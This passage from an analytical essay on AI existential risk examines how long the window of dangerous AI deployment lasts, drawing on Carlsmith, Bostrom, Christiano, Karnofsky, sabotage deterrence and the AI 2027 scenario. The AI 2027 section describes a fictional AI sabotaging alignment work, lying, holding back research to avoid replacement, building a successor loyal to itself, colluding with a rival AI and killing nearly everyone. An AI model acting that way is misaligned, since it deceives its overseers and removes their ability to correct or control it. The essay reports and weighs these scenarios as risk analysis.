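- In *recursive self-improvement*, one particular system improves itself and uses its new abilities to do so again.

A take-off can be fast, discontinuous or concentrated without having the other two features. For example, if ten companies kept pace with one another while progress accelerated exactly in line with the trend, the take-off could be fast without being discontinuous or concentrated.

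Carlsmith assumes none of the five, because people could lose power to many systems as well as to one. Chimpanzees have very little say in how the world is run, even though no single human rules it. If most of the best AI systems sought power against people's wishes and were also responsible for most scientific and economic growth, people would be in a weak position, even if they had got there gradually.

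The variants still affect how long the window lasts and who takes risks during it. A fast take-off leaves less time to learn from warning shots, and a concentrated one means that fewer actors matter. Because Carlsmith's argument is meant to hold with or without them, his 65% covers both a world with three hurried developers and one with hundreds of developers and decades of experience.

### Objections to the deployment premise

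Soares reviewed the report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, which also contains Carlsmith's replies. He gives the fourth premise a probability of 95%. In his view, it requires only that alignment take longer than the time between the first team building a sufficiently capable AGI and somebody deploying one. He thinks extending this time much would require worldwide coordination that civilisation is incapable of.

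Carlsmith expects the period to be longer. He thinks researchers will have years to learn about the real problem by working with sufficiently advanced systems. He also expects long delays before large-scale deployment, as with electricity and self-driving cars, though more because of bureaucracy, regulation and fear of new technology than because everyone will be careful. In his replies, he says people will give systems influence in stages, learn from what goes wrong and sometimes take the influence away. He therefore calls it misleading to imagine a "big red deploy button" that people press with no idea what will happen. Any stage could be fatal, but the risk at each one depends on what people have learned by then.

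Soares doesn't think it matters very much whether the final period lasts three months or three years. He thinks it matters more how well prepared people are when it begins. This makes sense if, like Yudkowsky, one expects the first few draws to decide the outcome.

They also disagree about warning shots. Soares thinks few systems will be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so there may be no large warning. He expects people to waste any warning they do get, and again points to COVID-19, betting that even this $10 trillion warning would not lead to a worldwide ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but thought a failed AI attack that killed 50 million people could lead to research bans and even threats to bomb large computing centres. Soares granted that this might be enough, but considered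 such a narrow failure too unlikely to rely on.

Open Philanthropy published a dozen reviews, and their probabilities for the fourth premise ran from 10% to 95%. The reviewer who gave 10% was optimistic about warning shots and found the comparison with climate change misleading, because far more people can emit carbon than will be able to build advanced AI. Another gave 90% and argued that Carlsmith's framing makes it easy to underrate the number of actors, because people tend to ask whether a particular system will get out of control, when safety requires that nobody deploy such a system. In 2023, a panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, gave a median of 25%.

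The reviewers may also have had windows of different lengths in mind. One expected advanced AI around 2030 and gave the premise 90%, which is about 6% a year over the 40 years to 2070. Another gave such AI only a 10% chance of arriving by 2070, but gave the premise 95% if it did. On his view it would probably arrive late in that period, and if ten years were left, 95% would mean a rate of 30% a year. Their yearly rates would then differ by a factor of five, even though they nearly agree on the premise.

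## Bostrom's first mover: a lead large enough to end the competition

Carlsmith allows for hundreds of developers because he doesn't assume that any of them pulls far ahead. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* explains how one could. A project that gets from human-level AI to superintelligence before its nearest rival reaches human level has no comparable competitor. That may give it a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world. If it uses this advantage to stop all other projects, the window closes after roughly one take-off.

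### Comparing the lead with the take-off

Bostrom's take-off begins when an AI matches the general intellectual ability of an ordinary adult, and ends when it is vastly more capable than all of humanity combined. The AI Futures Project uses different start and end points, so its 18 months can't be compared directly with his figures. Bostrom distinguishes three take-off speeds.

| Take-off | Length | What people can do meanwhile | Projects taking off at once |
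|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Almost nothing they haven't prepared in advance | Almost certainly one |
| Moderate | Months or years | Use existing institutions, but not build new ones | One or several |
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Test different approaches, train experts, negotiate treaties | Very probably several |

Bostrom considers a fast or moderate take-off more likely than a slow one. The speed depends on how much skilled effort goes into improving the AI and how hard the AI is to improve. He expects the effort to grow sharply during the take-off, at first because people see the AI's promise and invest more, and later because the AI does much of the work.

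To estimate how large a lead might be, Bostrom looks at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop. The runner-up was about 49 months behind with the fission bomb, 36 with the fusion bomb and 60 with missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads. It was about four months behind with satellites, four with intercontinental missiles and one with human spaceflight. All these leads are longer than a fast take-off and shorter than a slow one. If a take-off lasted a year, only the three longest leads would be enough for the leader to finish before its rival started.

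Suppose that several projects reach human-level AI four months apart, and that each then takes the same time to complete its take-off. If a take-off lasts one month, the leader finishes three months before the second project starts. If it lasts one year, three followers have started by the time the leader finishes, the third at that very moment. If it lasts three years, nine have started. The number of followers is roughly the length of the take-off divided by the interval between projects.

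### How a small lead can grow

Several projects can be in the take-off at the same time and still finish far apart. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point where the AI itself begins to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else. In his example, a project takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would reach superintelligence three months before its rival reached the crossover, and one with a four-month lead would do so one month before. The leader in the one-year case above could therefore gain a decisive advantage even though three followers had already started.

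Bostrom illustrates the acceleration with an equation. Let I be the AI's capability, and let c be the constant effort that comes from outside. If the AI puts all its capability into improving itself, and becomes easier to improve in proportion to its capability, then

dI/dt = (c + I) · I

The crossover comes when I equals c. If capability doubled every 18 months when only outside effort was improving the system, the first doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months, and capability grows without limit as the time since the crossover approaches 18 months. Suppose a follower is on the same curve, four months behind. When the leader reaches the crossover, it is about a third more capable than the follower. By the time the leader is a thousand times as capable as it was at the crossover, the follower is still four months behind but has reached only about six times the crossover level, so the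 leader is more than a hundred times as capable.

Real growth would slow as the AI approached physical limits, and the calculation assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. Bostrom accepts that imitation and espionage help followers, though the leader might prevent leaks, and a follower too far behind might be unable to use what it steals. But a follower that stole the leader's AI and had enough chips to run it would eliminate most of the lead at once.

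### One or two draws

If the leader stops everyone else as soon as it finishes, only projects that have already started a take-off count as draws. The table treats each start as one independent draw and again assumes four months between projects.

| Take-off | Draws | Cumulative risk at 5% per draw | Cumulative risk at 20% per draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 1 year | 4 | 19% | 59% |
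| 3 years | 10 | 40% | 89% |

A short take-off reduces the number of draws but doesn't make each one safer, and may well make each more dangerous because people have less time to notice that something is wrong. A single hurried draw with a 40% risk is as bad as ten independent draws with a 5% risk each. Someone who expects a first mover to end the competition should therefore worry mainly about how well prepared that one project is.

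A lead can give a developer time to prepare. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, that every month of lead matters for safety and that a tight race carries the greatest risks. With a one-month take-off and a four-month lead, a developer could spend three months on tests and still finish before its rival started. In the nine-plus-three-month take-off, it could spend only one month on tests, because with a longer delay the rival would reach the crossover before the leader finished.

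If the first mover's AI is misaligned, the AI holds the decisive advantage, and the time between buildable and alignable AI ends in catastrophe. A careful second project can't prevent this because it never gets the chance to finish.

### What a safe ending requires

A lead closes the window safely only if the leader's AI is aligned, the leader can stop the others, and it chooses to do so. Suppose the probabilities are 80%, 70% and 50%, each assuming the earlier conditions hold. There is then a 28% chance that the window closes safely and a 20% chance of catastrophe. In the remaining 52% of cases, the leader's AI is aligned but the window stays open. If three followers then each build an AI with a 20% risk of catastrophe, the total risk rises to 45%.

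Bostrom thinks an AI would be more likely than a human organisation to use a decisive advantage. People rarely risk everything they have for a chance at much more, and many have moral objections to seizing power. People who seize power together also have to fear each other. If 60 members of a group of 100 seize power from the other 40, nothing stops 35 of the 60 from turning on the remaining 25. A single AI does not have this problem and may not share the other inhibitions. A misaligned AI may therefore use an advantage that a well-meaning developer would not.

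The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, but this lead did not end the competition. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann advocated launching or threatening a first strike to keep the Soviet Union from building a bomb. The US government instead proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have ended its monopoly and put nuclear technology under international control. Stalin rejected the plan because the Soviet Union and its allies could easily have been outvoted. The arms race followed.

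It is unclear whether the United States could have used its early nuclear monopoly to end the competition. Bostrom says only that it may have had a decisive military advantage, or been able to get one. In the discussion of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading guide to his chapter, one reader argued that losing a few cities would not have crippled the Soviet Union, which had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. Superintelligence might give a far greater advantage than the early bombs did. Bostrom imagines a country that could disarm all others without killing anyone, and thinks it would be much more tempted to act.

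### A leader who lets others catch up

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Seth Herd asks what happens if the leader has aligned AI but doesn't stop the others. He expects the first AGIs to obey their owners, partly because obedience seems easier to achieve than good values and partly because people who run AGI projects like power. He also expects a fairly slow take-off, in which early AGI can't do anything as dramatic as destroying all the world's GPUs with nanomachines. A pivotal act would then mean hacking into rival projects and watching the whole world for new ones. It could fail or lead to nuclear war, and the people in charge might not dare to try.

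If they don't, more and more people own AGIs that can improve themselves. Eventually, one of the owners orders an AGI to hide, build up its strength and attack before anyone else does. Herd compares this to a single-round prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players, in which the first to attack probably wins. He notes that the world has so far survived a similar nuclear stand-off, but with only nine participants. If each owner had a 1% chance per year of ordering such an attack, the yearly risk would be about 9% with nine owners and 63% with a hundred.

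In this scenario, every AI does what its owner wants, so solving alignment removes the risk of misaligned AI without making the world safe. Herd counts permanent dictatorship among the disasters, along with extinction. Someone who counts only loss of control to AI could say that the window has closed, even though human survival is still at risk.

A reader objected that Herd contradicts himself. If the first attacker can defeat everyone, a leader with the same abilities can carry out a pivotal act, so the act isn't that difficult. Herd agreed that the abilities are the same, but replied that decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction, so the worst owner is the most likely to strike first. That answers the objection only if the leader waits. Herd later came to think the first owners would see the danger and probably attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one, before others caught up. He hopes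 they would declare a worldwide halt, enforce it with as little violence as possible and share the benefits of their AI to win other governments' support. He thinks a handful of governments with superintelligent AI could coexist for a while, but not indefinitely.

### Gradual and shared growth

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubts that a leader would get so far ahead. He argues in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that somebody will build a slightly worse version of AGI before anybody builds AGI itself, because the worse version is easier to build. It would already transform the economy, and would be almost as useful in war as AGI. The first project to reach superintelligence would therefore face rivals who already had very powerful AI, in a world that AI had changed beyond recognition.

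In the discussion of Grace's guide four years earlier, Christiano had agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised everyone else. Otherwise he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies. He was replying to a participant who disputed an estimate that a team with a $1 billion budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The participant argued that a project would not need half the world economy if it could take control of the most important armies or steal faster than the economy grew. Christiano noted that even a 10,000-fold increase would give the team only a modest fraction of the world's output. (It would be $10 trillion, or roughly an eighth of world output at the time.) He thought other people were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets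 by force than the firm was to rob the world.

The economist Robin Hanson defended an earlier form of this view in a long debate with Yudkowsky, published as a book. Hanson expected many projects to grow together by trading with and learning from one another. He also thought that AI would begin with uploaded human brains, which Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* considers less likely now that machine learning has progressed so much faster than brain uploading. But the case for shared growth depends on how much of each project's progress the others can buy, copy or steal, not on where AI comes from.

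Gradual progress does not by itself rule out a decisive lead, since Bostrom's equation has no jumps. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), who later led the AI Futures Project, made a case for this. He summarises the opposing view as holding that no project could out-innovate the rest of the world combined, and that coalitions would form against any leader. His reply concerns a "soft" take-off, which resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, a one-year lead equals 10 to 100 years of industrial development, and an army with weapons from 1900 would easily have beaten one with weapons from 1850. However, the comparison works only if leads stay about as long as they are now. If copying also became 10 to 100 times faster, the advantage would disappear. Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that one of his key arguments had an important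 flaw, and offered an improved version.

If Christiano and Hanson are right, the window contains many draws and no single developer can end it. But people would get to know fairly powerful systems before anyone built an overwhelming one, so later draws might be safer than a surprise first draw.

### Several cautious actors

In *Racing through a minefield*, Holden Karnofsky (2022), who co-founded Open Philanthropy, describes an ending that doesn't need a single winner. He compares AI developers to racers crossing a minefield where one mine could kill them all. Careful developers have to move fast enough that careless ones can't overpower them, but slowly enough not to cause a catastrophe themselves. He hopes that at any given time, the careful developers together will have enough power to contain the rest, either by stopping others from deploying misaligned AI or by limiting the damage when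 somebody does.

Karnofsky wants careful developers to share safety methods and evidence of danger widely, but to protect their AI systems from theft. They could also agree not to race each other, help governments find and stop dangerous projects, and use their own safe AI for defence. Security limits the number of actors, agreements reduce the number of draws, better alignment makes each system less likely to attack people, and defences make an attack less likely to succeed. If these measures halved all four factors, the hazard would fall to a sixteenth.

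Unlike a lone winner, the members of a coalition have to keep building stronger AI to stay ahead, so they keep taking risks of their own. Karnofsky finds the prospect nerve-wracking even if safe AI takes only about 10% more effort than dangerous AI, because so many developers might not make that effort. He doesn't expect ordinary commercial incentives to produce the measures he wants.

By July 2025, Karnofsky had joined the AI company Anthropic. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he rejected the common idea that all developers wish they could slow down but feel forced to race. If he is right, removing the pressure to race would not slow all of them, and containment would depend more on governments.

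### Sabotage

Rivals could also stop a leader before it finishes. Bostrom mentioned in 2014 that a powerful state might destroy a foreign project it could not acquire, especially if the host country had no effective deterrent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) develops this into a theory of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

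They distinguish two kinds of military superiority that AI might provide. A state with an AI-enabled cyberweapon could destroy an enemy's infrastructure, but the enemy would keep its nuclear weapons. A strategic monopoly, as they call the second kind, would also remove the nuclear threat, for example by revealing the position of every submarine and mobile missile launcher and intercepting whatever was left. Only the monopoly amounts to a decisive strategic advantage, so a leader could have much better AI than its rivals and still be unable to make a nuclear power stop competing.

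Hendrycks and colleagues take seriously the possibility of a runaway leader. They calculate that if automated research made progress ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year, and a four-month lead would equal 40 months at the old pace. But a rival could stop the leader without catching up, by disabling its computers. It could bribe or blackmail employees to tamper with training data, attack the cooling systems of data centres or, in the extreme case, bomb them. The leader could build underground, but that takes three to five times as long, may cost several hundred billion dollars and does not keep out hackers or disloyal employees. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore think a state that tries for a monopoly should expect its rivals to disable the project before completion. They expect a stalemate, enforced by threats, that might postpone superintelligence.

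Such a halt is possible only if the take-off is slow enough. A rival that needs two months to detect a take-off and disable the project can stop one that lasts a year but not one that lasts a month. The rival can act earlier, but then it has to judge which projects are dangerous before a take-off makes this obvious, and it might attack a data centre that only runs consumer services. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections, clear warnings about what would provoke an attack, and data centres far from cities. These measures could make mistakes rarer and less deadly, but they require a good deal of cooperation between states that are threatening each other.

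Deterrence also needs a small number of visible targets and governments that fear retaliation. The proposal therefore includes tracking advanced chips and keeping them away from terrorists and small hostile states. If the cost of dangerous AI fell until hundreds of groups could run it on ordinary hardware, no government could find and sabotage all their projects.

The threat may fail even between two superpowers. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials would accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. By contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton set a limit of three in a million for the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. A government willing to run a 10% risk of killing everyone may also be willing to risk air strikes on its data centres.

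## AI 2027: a take-off that leaves room for few deployers

A first mover's chance of ending the competition depends on how its lead compares with the length of its take-off. *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, gives figures for both in a scenario that follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, almost month by month. OpenBrain's American competitors are three to nine months behind, and in mid-2026 the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can do AI research, and in 2027 it goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence in nine months.

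### From automated coding to superintelligence

The scenario tracks how much faster OpenBrain improves its algorithms than it would without AI.

| Date | OpenBrain's AI | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a strong but scatterbrained coder | 1.5 times normal |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as top experts at research engineering | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4 times |
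| June 2027 | Agent-3, doing most of the research | 10 times |
| August 2027 | The first superhuman AI researcher | 25 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better at AI research than any human | 50 times |

An AI vastly better than the best human researchers follows in November, and one much better than the best humans at every cognitive task arrives in December.

These speeds already account for the time that experiments take. In March, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of its best coder working at 30 times human speed, but algorithmic progress is only four times as fast because the company still needs computing power for experiments and good judgement about which ones to run. Better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress. The other half comes from additional computing power, which keeps growing at its normal rate, so the tenfold speed-up in algorithmic progress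 in June makes overall progress about five times as fast.

China steals Agent-2 in February 2027. By August, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, and its AI speeds up research tenfold, as OpenBrain's did in June. At its average speed over those two months, OpenBrain has made algorithmic progress that would ordinarily take about three years.

### The vote and the two endings

In September, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. It does better on some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, as if it had been sabotaging the work, and tools for reading its internal states suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. In October, somebody leaks the researchers' memo about these findings to the press. A committee of company and government representatives then has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The evidence is circumstantial,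 and the United States could lose its two-month lead if the company pauses.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain carries on. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4, and the successor wins the committee's trust. In November, China is three months behind and frightened by evidence of misalignment. It offers large concessions for a pause, but the US president refuses. By the end of December, people have probably lost their last chance of staying in control. DeepCent's AI is misaligned too, and in 2029 the two AIs arrange a peace treaty that replaces them with a new system that serves the interests of both. The new system kills nearly everyone in mid-2030, two and a half years after people lost control. Until then, most people think alignment has been solved.

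In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes six to four to slow down. Researchers catch Agent-4 lying, shut it down and build Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. Because Safer-1 speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, OpenBrain has lost its whole lead by December. It recovers because the president uses emergency powers to shut down the AI projects of the five leading American competitors and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain. OpenBrain has an aligned AI in January 2028 and a superintelligent one in April.

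DeepCent's AI is still misaligned at that point, so the window stays open. It begins to close in July 2028, when the two AIs strike a bargain and both countries start replacing their chips with ones that run only treaty-compliant AI. The replacement takes several months. In return for agreeing to the bargain, DeepCent's AI receives a share of the resources in space.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote this ending second, as their best guess at how humans might stay in control from the same starting point. They do not recommend it as a plan. It requires researchers to get from a hostile AI to an aligned one in about three months, a president willing to close five companies, and a misaligned superintelligence that makes a deal instead of fighting.

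### Who gets a draw

Agent-4 is the first system in the scenario that is both hostile to its developer and better than people at AI research. If the window opens with Agent-4 in September 2027, it lasts about three months in the race ending and a little over a year in the slowdown ending. The opening could also be dated to January, when OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to escape, break into servers and copy itself. In that case, the second actor arrives only a month later, by theft.

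Only OpenBrain and DeepCent use AI as dangerous as Agent-4. In the race ending, most other companies do not catch up before people lose control. A company six months behind OpenBrain, for example, would not match Agent-4 until March 2028. In the slowdown ending, companies three to nine months behind would have matched it between December 2027 and June 2028, before the treaty. If all five American competitors had stayed in the race, there would have been seven actors instead of two. If each actor carried a single, independent 20% risk, the cumulative risk would have been 79% instead of 36%.

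The two companies each take more than one draw, since OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with four successive systems in the slowdown ending. Their draws are also far from independent. Both companies' AIs become misaligned in much the same way, because training rewards them for looking good to people who can't check their work.

The assumption that one American company is clearly ahead soon looked doubtful. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals only one month behind. In the original scenario, such rivals would have matched Agent-4 in October 2027, the month of the vote. Four actors would then have had a draw even in the race ending, and a company that stopped to investigate its AI would have lost its lead within weeks.

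### How the forecast has held up

When Kokotajlo and colleagues published the scenario, they considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, he says that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and that its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. In July 2025, the group pushed back its median for a superhuman coder by a year and a half.

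A later start doesn't by itself lengthen the window. If AI automates coding in 2029 and superintelligence still follows nine months later, about as many actors get a chance to deploy it, as long as the followers are as far behind as before.

In the scenario, algorithmic progress runs at 1.5 times its normal speed in early 2026 and at twice its normal speed with the latest version of Agent-1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects figures that are roughly comparable with these speed-ups. In a 2026 survey by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported a roughly fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company described in April 2026.

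These numbers measure different things, though they look close. A programmer who writes code four times as fast still has to wait for experiments, so research as a whole speeds up by less. People also tend to overrate how much AI helps them, and a 2025 experiment with experienced programmers found that AI slowed them down. Anthropic also compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. This suggests that AI is improving at the research judgement that Agent-3 initially lacks, although the company was assessing its own product.

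### When AI research speeds itself up

The take-off in *AI 2027* requires each improvement in AI to bring the next one sooner. Better AI does research faster, but the easiest discoveries come first, so each improvement takes more research than the last. Improvements therefore speed up only if the pace of research grows faster than the amount of research each one takes.

Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need only half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. Let R be research effort. Economists often write progress as

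dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

where λ describes how much additional effort helps and β how quickly progress gets harder. The growth rate of A is then R^λ/A^β, which falls over time if effort stays constant and β is positive. Now suppose AI contributes to the research, so that a 1% rise in efficiency raises research effort by k%. Growth speeds up by itself only if

(λ/β) · k > 1

The ratio λ/β is the return to research, the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises for each 1% rise in effort. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) simulate this loop in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, written for the research organisation Forethought. They assume that AI has fully automated AI research, that computing power stays fixed, and that AI's cognitive labour increases in proportion to the quality of its software. If research needed only that labour, k would be 1, and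 whether software progress accelerated would depend only on whether λ/β was above 1.

For example, suppose AI software takes 12 months to double in quality and each doubling also doubles the research effort. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes nine months and the third just under seven, so the first five take about three years instead of five. If each doubling needs 2.5 times as much work, the second takes 15 months and the third almost 19, so progress slows down.

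*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the same contest as a reproduction number, like an epidemic's. When the number is above one, the effects of small improvements grow with each development cycle, and below one they fade. AI research can pass this threshold before anyone notices an acceleration, since a second doubling that takes nine months instead of 12 could easily look like luck. Progress can also be very fast below the threshold, for instance if a company hires many more researchers.

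### How strong the loop was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate whether the condition already holds. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, which makes the return to research about 1. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to roughly double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

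The best available evidence suggests that the gain per point is below the threshold. Anthropic's leading public model gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Even if the fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's staff were accurate and all of it came in that period, it would be only 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required about a tenfold gain.

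At 9% per point, the left side of the condition is about 0.56. A loop of that strength can't keep accelerating without more people and chips. But if people and chips kept increasing at the same rate, the loop would eventually make algorithmic progress 1/(1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3 times as fast as without it.

The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving, and estimates of that rate vary. The table keeps the assumption that research effort triples every year.

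| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI has estimated a tenfold yearly improvement when all stages of training are included. If he is right, the reported fourfold gain would already be enough. But if the true gain was only twofold, that is about 4% per point, too little in every row. Research effort may also have more than tripled recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If the extra effort didn't speed up progress much, the return to research is lower than 1 and the threshold is higher.

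The calculation is therefore weak evidence that the loop was not yet sustaining itself, and is of little use for predicting 2027. Cunningham and colleagues expect each point to become more valuable for research, just as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Two of them write in METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. A summary of Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* calls the evidence for increasing returns suggestive but highly uncertain.

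Forecasters disagree as well. In a small METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computing power (chips and better algorithms combined) would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor unaided would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast is compatible with the survey's, since AI could take over all the research while discoveries get harder faster than it improves.

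### What could stall it

The loop could weaken if computing power ran short. *AI 2027* already allows for part of this problem. In September 2027, OpenBrain's 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think at 50 times human speed, which amounts to 15 million researchers, but they make progress only 50 times as fast. A further problem is that many algorithmic improvements may pay off only in larger training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms have improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with

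C = min(A, T) · T

where C is capability and T is training computing power. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the developer gets more chips. OpenBrain would be vulnerable to this, because in June 2027 it decides against starting new giant training runs. It is possible, though, that researchers found methods suited to large models only because they kept getting more chips, and that they would find other methods if the supply stopped growing.

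AI may also speed up only part of the work. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI makes one of them almost free, training becomes only about twice as efficient. Progress surges and then stalls, unless AI learns to improve the other process too.

Training and testing a new model also takes time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can't shoot up towards infinity unless the time for each cycle of improvement shrinks towards zero. In the earlier example, where each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, a minimum of three months per cycle would stop the acceleration at the sixth doubling. Software would then keep improving 16-fold every year. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) argue that better algorithms have historically made training runs and experiments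 more efficient too, so the cycle could keep getting shorter.

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* argues that an AI might choose not to build a successor it can't reliably align, because it would face the same danger from doing so as people do. Agent-4 holds back research that would lead to its replacement, but only until it can make the next system loyal to itself. The objection therefore applies mainly to AIs that are good at improving AI but bad at aligning it.

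Even if using AI to speed up AI research works, the resulting systems might excel at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but improve slowly at politics, military strategy or biology. In *AI 2027*, it takes less than a month to go from an AI vastly better than people at AI research to one much better than people at everything. If that step took five years, the leading developer would have a brilliant AI researcher but might have no way to stop its competitors.

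Slow deployment and public opposition could also delay the take-off. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. These obstacles make a long take-off more likely, but they may not affect every company equally. A company short of chips in America may fall behind a Chinese company that has enough.

### A take-off five times slower

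Kokotajlo and colleagues thought the progress AI 2027 describes for that year could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. In the scenario's race ending, people lose control about three months after Agent-4 appears. At five times the speed, this would take less than three weeks, and only OpenBrain would reach Agent-4's level in that time. At a fifth of the speed, it would take 15 months, long enough for DeepCent and all five American competitors to reach that level too if they stayed no more than nine months behind.

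If each actor makes one independent draw with a 20% risk, the cumulative risk is 20% in the fast version, which has one actor, and 79% in the slow version, which has seven. But the slow version also gives people an extra year to study Agent-4 and its rivals. In that year, they would have to cut the risk per draw to about 3% for seven actors to be no more dangerous than one.

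## Pilz, Heim and Brown: the falling cost of a fixed capability

The take-off in *AI 2027* leaves most companies no time to catch up. If progress is slower, the number of developers in the window depends largely on how much a dangerous system costs to build. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) work out who benefits as that cost falls. They look at the cost of a fixed capability, meaning a set level of performance, rather than the cost of the best model of the day, which has mostly gone up.

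Training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The computing used to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

### Access and performance

Training gets cheaper because chips do more calculations per dollar and because better algorithms need fewer calculations. Pilz and colleagues combine the two in one expression:

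p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on training, f_h converts it into a number of calculations, and f_a converts those into performance p. Both functions rise over time, so a given level of performance costs less each year and more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys a better model each year, which they call the performance effect.

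In their example, a large company, a smaller one and an individual all keep their budgets constant. The large company reaches a new capability first, then the smaller one, and eventually the individual. By then the large company can do things nobody else can. Large developers should therefore be the first to find most dangerous capabilities, although they may not notice them at once if they test their models poorly. But AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth of GPT-3's computing power to train, so a small laboratory might be first with a specialised tool that helps people make bioweapons.

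In practice, leading AI developers increase their budgets over time. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, about 20 times as much as GPT-3. Leaders also publish less than they used to, so followers get new algorithms later. Both widen the lead, but the price of an existing capability still falls.

A lead is useful for defence, because a developer with a better model can find and fix software flaws before others use weaker models to exploit them. It may help much less in biology, where even an excellent protein model might not find a cure for a poison designed with a somewhat weaker one. The lead also shrinks when performance approaches a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so better algorithms since then have mostly helped developers who were behind.

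### When the leaders hold back

Most of the paper is about misuse, but a short passage deals with AI that nobody can control. Such a system would be hard to use for defence, and developers who put safety before capability could lose part of their lead. Even if the leaders recognise the danger and never deploy the system, training keeps getting cheaper, so more developers become able to build it. Pilz and colleagues think this greatly increases the risk that somebody eventually deploys it. A joint pause has the same weakness, since it probably works only while few developers have reached the dangerous level.

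This is close to point 4 of *AGI Ruin*, with a clearer mechanism but no dates. Pilz and colleagues drew their curves only to illustrate the idea. How much time the leaders' restraint would gain depends on how fast training gets cheaper, which other researchers have tried to measure.

### How fast training gets cheaper

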